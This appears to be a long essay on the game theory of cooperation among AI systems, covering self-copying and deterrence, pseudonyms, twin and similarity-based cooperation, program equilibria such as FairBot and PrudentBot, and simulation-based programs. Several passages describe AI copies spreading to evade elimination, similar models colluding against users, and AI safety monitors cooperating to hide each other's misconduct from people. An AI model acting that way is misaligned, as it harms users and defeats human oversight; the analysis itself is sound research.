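Suppose that B runs m copies of itself in different places, and that an attack by A finds and destroys each copy with probability 0.9. If the outcomes for different copies are independent, A eliminates B with probability 0.9^m. The last column of the table applies this to the patient attacker described earlier, who gives up 10 points to attack and gets 5 points per round if the attack succeeds or 1 if it fails.

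| Copies of B | Chance that A eliminates B | A prefers attack to cooperation if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.35 | Never |
| 50 | 0.005 | Never |

This attacker needs a better than even chance of success, however patient it is, so seven copies are enough to deter it.

If A can attack repeatedly, the number of copies matters less than whether B can replace them. Without replacements, a second attack raises the chance of eliminating all 50 copies from 0.5 per cent to 61 per cent. If B restores all 50 after each attack, 20 attacks have only about a 10 per cent chance of eliminating B.

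To deter anyone, a surviving copy must also be able to retaliate. A stored backup that nobody runs cannot do so, and a copy that has lost its datacentres and money may be too weak.

If only one side can copy itself, only that side gains protection. An AI system with copies on several continents could attack people with little risk of being eliminated in return, while the people would be as vulnerable as before. If both sides have copies that can survive and retaliate, the game continues after any attack, and the threat of permanent retaliation can again deter attacks. Each side also has less reason to strike first out of fear, because it can wait and still retaliate if attacked.

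All of this depends on the copies being independent, which is doubtful because identical programs have identical flaws. Suppose A has a 20 per cent chance of having a method that works against every copy at once, and otherwise finds each copy with probability 0.9, as before. A then eliminates ten copies with probability 0.48 and fifty with probability 0.20, and adding a thousand more makes almost no difference. B could vary its copies to avoid shared flaws, but they might then stop acting alike. Even separately developed systems may share weaknesses. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found similar errors, and similar susceptibility to attack, in language models from different companies.

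### Punishing a player that can change its name

Retaliation and reputation both depend on a target that persists. A system that can delete a copy with a bad record and start a fresh one under a new name may escape both.

Friedman and Resnick studied the same problem among people on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Some players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

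If names are permanent, the players can all cooperate and punish anyone whose record shows a breach. But if players can change names freely, one can defect and then return as an apparent newcomer. As long as others trust newcomers, it earns 2 points a round instead of 1. The players could instead agree that everyone will defect forever after any defection, so that a cheat would ruin its own future too. But then a single mistake would end all cooperation, and in a large population someone makes a mistake almost every round.

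Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay dues. A newcomer must cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against it. If a tenth of the players leave after each round and mistakes are rare, the dues work as follows:

1. An established player can gain 1 point by defecting against a cooperator, but it must then take a new name to escape punishment.
2. Established players defect in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer therefore expects about −0.05 points in its first round, while an established player expects 1.06.
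3. Changing names costs the cheat 1.11 points if it is still in the game in the next round. The chance of that is 90 per cent, so its expected loss is 1 point, which cancels the gain.

Dues reduce the average payoff from 1 point per round to about 0.95. In general, the loss is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players that leave after each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Nobody can tell honest newcomers from cheats, so the newcomers have to accept bad treatment.

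An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to a rich player than to a poor one. A fee that deters the rich player must be worth at least 111 points to the poor one, who can expect only about 10 points from its whole time in the game. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single identifier that cannot be replaced, using encryption to hide which person holds it.

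Ford and Strauss (2008) agree that the trouble comes from disposable identities, not from anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where everyone who attends in person gets one online persona. An AI system can't attend in person, and a thousand copies could each truthfully claim to be a separate running program. An equivalent scheme for AI would have to tie identifiers to something the system can't duplicate at will, such as its legal owner or the hardware it runs on.

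Copying can also make reputation matter more if other players recognise every copy as the same system, because a misdeed by one copy then damages the prospects of all of them. Even a copy that will never meet its current partner again has a reason to behave well, provided it cares how others treat the remaining copies.

### Growing without scoring

In Axelrod's simulated ecology, a program could become more common only by scoring well. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports a similar simulation in which language models with higher payoffs became more common. When the models played each other repeatedly, this selection raised their average performance from 0.59 to 0.99, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

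A system with enough computing power can multiply without scoring well. Suppose 100 tit-for-tat players meet at random, with w at 0.9. They earn 30 points from each match with one another, while a lone constant defector earns 14 from each of its matches, so selection by score would remove the defector. But if the defector can first make more than 1,600 copies of itself, tit-for-tat players will meet each other so rarely that they score less on average than the defectors, and selection will favour defection. The defector's own average falls to about 10 points per match, so making that many copies makes sense only if it values its total score or the control it gains by being in the majority.

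Copying can also provoke a war. Suppose A and B start with equal numbers of running copies, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If A can quadruple its copies before the next round, B's chance of winning will fall from 1/2 to 1/5. In Powell's model, with w at 0.9 and a war that destroys a tenth of the resource, B does better to attack immediately. Even if A has no plans to copy itself, B may attack if A cannot credibly promise not to make copies.

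Hardware limits could make such a promise easier to believe, because copies need computers to run on and a large datacentre is hard to hide. Stored backups help a system survive without adding to its strength, as long as it lacks spare hardware to run them. Two rivals might therefore agree to allow each other plenty of backups but limit how many copies each can run at once.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

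Reciprocity needs later rounds, but two copies might cooperate in a game they play only once. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players think alike and know it. Suppose A believes that its twin's choice will match its own with probability r, whichever choice A makes.

- If A cooperates, it expects 3r points.
- If A defects, it expects r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r points.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if r is 5/7 or more, about 71 per cent. At r = 0.9, A expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

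This calculation treats A's own choice as evidence of what its twin will do, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theorists object that A cannot influence its twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains their view that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not evidence of one. Let c be the probability that the twin cooperates. If nothing A does can change c, then A expects 3c points from cooperating and 1 + 4c from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + c. A causal theorist can accept that two such twins will both defect and get 1 point each, but would say that neither could have done better by cooperating alone.

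The philosopher John Leslie (1991) replied that a person with an exact double can "quasi-cause" what the double does. If the double is certain to throw a stone whenever the person does, throwing a stone ensures that the double throws one too. Leslie accepts that this is not true causation, but considers it just as good for getting things done. His reply is most convincing for identical programs that contain no randomness and receive the same inputs, since they cannot produce different outputs, and less convincing for players who are only similar.

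Under both theories, a developer should make two copies cooperate with each other if they will run the same code. Even a causal theorist would do this, because choosing the code causes both copies' moves.

Two copies face no dilemma if they share a goal, such as getting the same bridge built, because a gain for one is also a gain for the other. But if they work for different customers who want the same contract, each copy may have a reason to defect.

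### Cooperation between similar players

Exact copies are less common than the number of people using the same AI model might suggest. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that merely similar programs can also cooperate in a one-shot game. Two owners each submit a program with a threshold. Each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are, and cooperates if the number is no higher than its threshold. In one example, this number is the gap between the thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

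If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and earn 3 points. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Its program then defects 20 per cent of the time, but because the programs have become less alike, the other program defects 10 per cent of the time. The owner who lowered the threshold gets 2.9 points. This argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, since each owner's choice of program affects the other program's input.

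Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks to play a more complex one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Networks that only learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. But after preliminary training in which they played copies of themselves and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. Across all 28 pairs, the average payoff was −2.77, a little closer to the −1 for full cooperation than to the −5 for mutual defection.

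Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models without this kind of training respond to similarity. They asked nine models to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When not told about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, but only 70 per cent of the time.

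The models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly trying to maximize their own payoffs, not the total for both players. Kundu and colleagues represent this reasoning with a number b, the probability that if A abandons a shared plan, B does too. If the plan is to cooperate, a player that defects expects b + 5(1 − b), or 5 − 4b, with the usual payoffs. Cooperation is therefore stable when b is at least 0.5. (This is lower than 5/7 because A now assumes that B will cooperate unless A itself defects.) The general condition is

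b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

the same formula as the threshold for w under permanent retaliation. A matching defection takes the place of later punishment, so cooperation no longer depends on how long the game will last.

But the models were bad at judging what the similarity scores meant. Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised that a score was meaningless when the researchers said it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Even so, when that score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 about 67 per cent. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use false scores to manipulate AI agents. The experiment collected only ten responses per condition, and more capable models may be more sceptical.

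### Do many copies count as one player?

If each copy cares only about its own payoff, there are as many players as copies, and punishing one may not deter the others. If all the copies serve a single goal, it makes more sense to treat them as one player. A loss to one copy then matters only if it sets back the common goal, and some copies may accept heavy losses to help the rest.

A team from the University of Southampton did this deliberately in 2004, when organisers reran Axelrod's tournament for its twentieth anniversary. The new rules let researchers enter several programs and added noise, which sometimes reversed a program's move. The team won, and the University of Southampton (2004) said its programs could "recognise and collude with one another despite the noise".

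*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes a team of programs that began each match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. To keep noise from hiding the password, the team used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver understand a message even if parts of it are wrong. Ordinary members then cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders. When they met their leader, they kept cooperating while it defected, which gave it 5 points per round and them nothing. The team entered four groups of 28 programs, and one of the leaders won with 13 per cent more points than the best outsider.

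*Tit for Tat*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argued that the result had little theoretical significance. Tit for tat apparently still scored more than the average Southampton program, so Southampton's strategy made sense only because the tournament rewarded the single highest score. According to the post, a team of tit-for-tat players would not need passwords, since they always cooperate with each other.

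The point about scoring is right, but tit-for-tat players do not always cooperate when there is noise, because one accidental defection starts a series of reprisals. Rogers and colleagues tested this in simulations with 18 outside strategies and a 10 per cent chance of error. With five team programs, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round and the team as a whole 2.35, while the best outsider averaged 2.22 and tit for tat 2.10. The other members lost fewer points by sacrificing for the leader than they gained by cooperating reliably among themselves. When programs could multiply only through their scores, one of the team's five members eventually took over the population in 94 per cent of simulations.

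### Are outsiders safer?

When the team in these simulations grew from two programs to five, the average score of every outside strategy fell. Tit for tat went from 2.21 to 2.10 points per round, and a program that always cooperated went from 2.00 to 1.82. Oesterheld and colleagues' preliminary training has a related effect, teaching networks to cooperate with copies and defect against players unlike themselves. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties.

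Copies that always agree also remove a common safeguard, which is that some of the participants needed for an attack may refuse. Suppose an attack needs 100 participants, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 take part is only 0.6 per cent if they decide independently, but 95 per cent if they are copies that always make the same decision. The same uniformity could occasionally protect outsiders, because if one copy refuses, all the others will too.

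Harmony among copies has some advantages for outsiders. Copies that trust one another don't need to arm against each other, so bystanders are less likely to get caught in fights between them. A group that acts as one player can also make a promise on behalf of all its members, and outsiders can deter the whole group by threatening something all its members value. But outsiders need some power to enforce the promise or carry out the threat.

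Similarity protects only those who are similar enough. When Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four developers on moral, personality and decision-making questions, agreement was always above 60 per cent. If that were enough to sustain cooperation, AI systems from rival companies could cooperate with each other and still exclude people. An AI system that thought a person was equally likely to match its choice or differ from it would expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

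## How reading each other's code can replace the shadow of the future

Players who are not alike can still cooperate in a game they play only once if each can read the other's program and respond to it. Two of Axelrod's stipulations then no longer hold, because each player may be able to work out the other's next move, and a player that hands its decision to a program is committed to whatever that program does.

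### Program equilibrium

Suppose that A and B each own a computer program that will play the prisoner's dilemma for them.

1. Each owner submits a program without having seen the other's.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program and then either cooperates or defects.
3. The owners receive the usual payoffs, and the game ends.

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could gain by submitting a different program. In the ordinary one-shot game, A gains 2 points by switching from cooperation to defection, because B's move stays the same. Here, B's program reads the program A submits, so if A submits a different one, B's move may change too.

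Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither responds to the code it reads. Cooperation becomes possible but not inevitable, as in the repeated game.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea of players reading each other's code to the economist R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in a 1998 book, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. The game theorist Ken Binmore had also considered players that exchange their code, but he thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

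A company's bylaws or a contract with published terms could also count as a program in this sense. But the model fits AI agents most literally, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models can already read and write such programs.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all used essentially the same program. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. (A program can obtain its own text as an extra input, or its author can write it so that it reproduces that text.)

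Suppose B has submitted this program. If A submits the same one, both cooperate and A gets 3 points. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, so A gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does best to submit the same program, and so does B.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one author writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs would defect. Owners could avoid this by agreeing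 on a text beforehand, but probably not if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart.

A program could instead cooperate with any program whose text is on an approved list, but someone would have to choose the list in advance. Checking the other program for reassuring words is even worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries did this, and believes that the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

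### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would examine what the other program does rather than how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so arithmetic can express claims about what they will do.

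FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate too, so no program can exploit it as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. But it is not obvious what two FairBots will do when they play each other, because each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science students and faculty a version of this question. After five minutes of discussion, around 95 per cent predicted that the proof searches would fail and the programs would defect.

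In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

This is surprising because "if it has a proof, it is true" sounds like something we could safely assert about any statement. Löb's theorem implies that a sound system can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway. For two FairBots, however, there is a simple reason why a proof of cooperation would make cooperation happen, which is that the programs act on such proofs. The argument, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, runs as follows:

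1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, and FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does. Both facts follow from the code.
2. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. It would also prove that each one cooperates.
3. Each program would then have the proof it needs, so both would cooperate.
4. Steps 1 to 3 therefore prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
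5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both cooperate.
6. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues summarize the reasoning behind the theorem used in step 5. In this case, the reasoning depends on a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct within arithmetic. Let K be the sentence "If K has a proof, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose K has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that K has one.
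2. Combining K with the fact that K has a proof gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. As we have seen, both programs cooperate if there is a proof that they do. So if K has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. But this conclusion is K itself, so we have just proved K.
5. Since K has a proof, step 2 supplies a proof that both programs cooperate.

The proof has a finite length because the self-referring sentence avoids the regress most people expect, in which FairBot 1 needs a proof about FairBot 2's proof about FairBot 1, and so on.

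### When the default is to trust

The same reasoning cannot lead two FairBots to defect, because FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection.

Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

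Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. They could not prove it, partly because a proof system might not treat cooperation and defection symmetrically. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete proof system and settled the question with a transposition argument, which swaps the two moves.

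To see how such an argument can work, suppose that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns a proof that CUPOD cooperates into a proof that FairBot defects, and vice versa. So if both programs search proofs up to the same length, either both find their proofs or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, contradicting the proofs. Neither search can therefore succeed, so FairBot defects by default and gets 5 points, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 0.

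Critch and colleagues note that two organisations may cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to predict a betrayal. If the organisations then let each other inspect their inner workings, the expectation of defection may become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations expecting such inspection should first adopt a policy like FairBot's, under which they cooperate once they have evidence that the other side will.

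### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against a constant defector.

The second test requires a stronger proof system. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that Peano arithmetic has no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that even one statement has no proof would show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

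The table gives the points that each program on the left earns against each program along the top.

| | Exact match | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table. It does not cooperate with a player that cooperates unconditionally, however easily it can verify that player's cooperation, so transparency protects a cooperator only if the cooperator's program would also punish defection.

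### Proofs of limited length

No one could run FairBot as described, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version searches only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough.

A CUPOD limited to proofs of ten characters would cooperate even with a constant defector, because ten characters are too few to prove that the defector will defect. Critch and colleagues estimate that a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

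Critch's result also covers programs that differ in their code or programming language. Two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each searches far enough for that proof, with some allowance for the length of the other's code. Critch and colleagues point out that this rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. If a program's code is tangled, others may defect against it even though it is designed to cooperate.

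Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, because 100 symbols can form 10^100 texts of 50 characters. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs began with the text of the known proof, they could finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two FairBots with a more general search method, but leave this as an open problem.

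Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Today's leading AI systems are such networks, so an approach that requires proofs may not apply to them directly.

### Cooperating by simulation

Another way to learn what a program will do is to run it. If A's program simply runs B's and copies the result, while B's does the same with A's, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small random element. His program works as follows:

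1. With probability e, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose both owners submit this program with e = 0.1. A's program has a 90 per cent chance of running B's, which in turn has a 90 per cent chance of running A's, and so on. The chain contains nine simulations on average, and fewer than one chain in 30,000 goes beyond 100. The last program in the chain cooperates outright. The program that ran it copies that move, and so does each program further up, including the original. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even though e is small.

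Now suppose that B submits this program and A submits a constant defector. With probability e, B's program cooperates at once and A gets T. Otherwise it runs A's program, observes the defection and defects too, so A gets P. Submitting the defector is no better than mutual cooperation if

R ≥ eT + (1 − e)P,

which we can rearrange as

1 − e ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The same threshold applies in the repeated game under permanent retaliation, where w, the chance of a further round, takes the place of 1 − e, the chance of a further simulation. With the usual payoffs, both chances must be at least 0.5. A constant defector also does equally well in the two settings, averaging 1.4 points per round in a repeated game with w = 0.9 and expecting 1.4 points from a single game with e = 0.1.

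Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, with the outright cooperation as the first round and each copied move as a later one. This suggests a second threshold, because an opponent of tit for tat can also alternate between defection and cooperation. In the program game, A can submit a program that defects only some of the time. A small increase in its probability of defecting raises that of B's program by 1 − e times as much. Near full cooperation, A gains T − R from its own defections and loses R − S from B's, so 1 − e must also be at least (T − R)/(R − S). This threshold is 2/3, the same as for tit for tat.

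The next table shows what A can expect when B submits the simulation program.

| e | Chance of a further simulation | A always cooperates | A always defects | A defects one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.82 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.14 |

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which make both thresholds 1/3. This agrees with the note's result that two simulation programs are in equilibrium for any e up to 2/3.

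The main difference from the repeated game is that a program's owner can choose e, whereas players usually cannot choose how likely they are to meet again. A smaller e deters defection more strongly but takes more computing time, an average of 99 simulations at e = 0.01. It also reduces the program's losses to opponents that always defect, because the program cooperates with them less often.

### Responding before an attack succeeds

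Permanent retaliation cannot deter a successful elimination, but a program that reads its opponent's code can respond in the same round.

Suppose that A and B each choose once between waiting and striking, and that a strike eliminates an opponent that waits. Each player's points cover its whole future. Both get 3 points if they wait and 1 if they both strike. If only one strikes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither knows anything about the other's code, each does best by striking. But if B submits a FairBot that waits only when it can prove that A's program will wait, A gets 3 points by submitting another FairBot and only 1 by submitting a program that strikes. Against the simulation program with e = 0.1, an attacker would get 1.4 points on average.

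Lowering e also doesn't make attack more attractive, whereas raising w can when elimination is possible. Simulated rounds have no payoffs, so they extend the threat of punishment without increasing what the survivor can win. However, the threat works only if B's response can hurt A in the same round, and B may be unable to do that if it is much weaker.

### Do different methods work together?

Owners might agree that code should be readable without agreeing on how to read it. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulation program all cooperate with one another, and that each pairing is an equilibrium. The same is true of a FairBot variant that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. The exact-match program cooperates with none of them.

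FairBot cooperates with the simulation program for much the same reason as it cooperates with itself. If there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the simulation program does too because it copies FairBot's move. Since a proof that the simulation program cooperates would guarantee that it does, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

The simulation program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, so PrudentBot cannot prove that the program would certainly defect against one. With e = 0.1, PrudentBot needs a slightly weaker test that requires only a 90 per cent chance of defection. If the test required 95 per cent, PrudentBot would always defect against the simulation program, which would then cooperate only 10 per cent of the time.

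These results show that programs can cooperate even when their designs differ greatly. But as Oesterheld told Filan, researchers have no formal definition of a robust program equilibrium. It is also unclear how a program should respond to one that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, since punishing small departures too harshly could end cooperation that both owners want.

### The folk theorem for programs

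Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, and each player receives at least its security level. The programs check that every other program has the agreed text, and limit the payoff of any player whose program does not.

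| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Many, with w close to 1 | One |
| What players must observe | Past moves | The other program's code |
| When punishment comes | In later rounds | In the same round |
| Possible payoffs above the security level | Any mix of outcomes | Mixes that need no coordination between random choices |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two theorems allow the same payoffs above the security level, but in other games they differ. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 2 points for meeting at their preferred place, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 if they miss each other. In a repeated game, they can average 1.5 points each by taking turns. If their programs play only once and choose independently at random, the best equal result is an average of 0.75 each. A coin toss that both programs could observe would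 raise that average to 1.5.

Reading code can replace the shadow of the future, but it does not determine how the players share the gains. The folk theorem for programs allows outcomes as unfair as the ordinary one does. Suppose A's program cooperates with probability two-thirds, B's always cooperates, and each defects if the other program's text is anything else. A expects about 3.7 points and B expects 2, the same averages as in the earlier example of lasting exploitation. B's owner still does best by submitting this program, because any other would get at most 1 point against A's.

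Tennenholtz's proof uses programs without loops, which always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows general programs and lowers the payoffs the longer the programs run, so a long inspection may use up part of the gain from cooperation.

### What simulation can and cannot reach

The folk theorem relies on exact matching, with all its fragility. Cooper and colleagues therefore asked whether simulation could reach the same outcomes.

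Oesterheld's original program is limited, especially with more than two players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, and the number of simulations may grow without end. Simulating only one other player, chosen at random, avoids this but may not reveal which player to punish.

In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect and keep 8 points. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it with a transfer. Player 2 gets less than 6 only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also defects, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and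 sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many imaginary rounds have passed, and each program simulates everyone's moves in all the earlier rounds to identify who defected first. The process still ends because every simulation starts from an earlier round than the program running it. With this change, simulation can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its security level.

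Without shared random numbers, a modified version still reaches more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, including full cooperation in the three-player example. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no program of this kind can reach every outcome that exact matching can. Which outcomes simulation can reach in that case is still an open question.

### Checking the proofs by machine

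Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as Critch's audiences found. In 2026, two projects rewrote parts of the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program with itself. Its automated system, which turns plain-language descriptions into checked theorems, re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help. The project also found many cooperative equilibria that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma lacks.

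Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to check their results, including the outcome of FairBot against CUPOD. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about the length of a proof, they state that dependence in the theorem. These checks confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but cannot show that real AI systems will satisfy those assumptions.

### From programs to learned parameters

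A neural network learns through many small changes to its numerical parameters, so its designers do not write an explicit rule like FairBot's. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a simple model of this process. Each player chooses one number. A higher number makes that player more likely to cooperate, and a coupling strength, γ, determines how much it also makes the other player more likely to cooperate. When γ is zero, neither player responds to the other's number.

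Suppose both players start with an even chance of cooperating, and each adjusts its number to increase its own payoff. With the usual payoffs, a player loses 1.5 points for each unit of increase in its own probability of cooperating, and gains 3.5 for each unit of increase in the other's. A higher number therefore pays if 3.5γ is greater than 1.5, or γ is above 3/7. Todorov and colleagues' general formula for the threshold is

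(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

This threshold determines only the initial direction of learning. If γ is 0.5 and the numbers run from −5 to 5, learning at first moves towards cooperation, but mutual cooperation at the top of the range is not an equilibrium, because a player that drops from 5 to −5 while the other stays at 5 raises its expected payoff from about 3 points to 4.6. Todorov and colleagues therefore provide a separate test for whether a player could gain by leaving the cooperative end of the range.

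Todorov and colleagues also replaced the fixed coupling with a small neural network that learned how strongly to respond. Players learned to cooperate if their coupling started above the threshold, but not reliably if they started with none. Access to another system's parameters may therefore do little for cooperation if neither system already responds to what it can see. They acknowledge that their model assumes full access to the other player's parameters and covers only two players in symmetrical positions.

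### Partial knowledge

Real AI systems will often know much less about each other. One may be able to question another without seeing how it works, or may know only which company made it. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program is told how likely it is that the other owner submitted each possible program. With complete information, this is the usual program game, while with no information the owners are in effect choosing between cooperation and defection, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

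In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when higher-scoring programs became more common over time, as in Axelrod's simulated ecology.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this partly as a danger. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another's work and report any misconduct. If each system would gain individually by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means hiding misconduct from people. The researchers therefore suggest that designers of such methods control how much the systems can learn about each other.

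## Where code inspection fails to protect the weaker player

Reading each other's code can let players make binding promises and threats, but it does not give them anything to offer or any way to do harm. The folk theorem for programs, as Cooper and colleagues state it, already reflects this limit because it requires that each player get at least its security level. A strong player's security level may include what it would earn after eliminating the weak one.

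### What programs can enforce

Suppose A can eliminate B whenever it likes, and B can't prevent this or lower A's payoff from doing so. While both exist, they earn 6 points per round together and can divide them in any way. Alone, A would earn 4. A's security level is therefore 4, and B's is 0.

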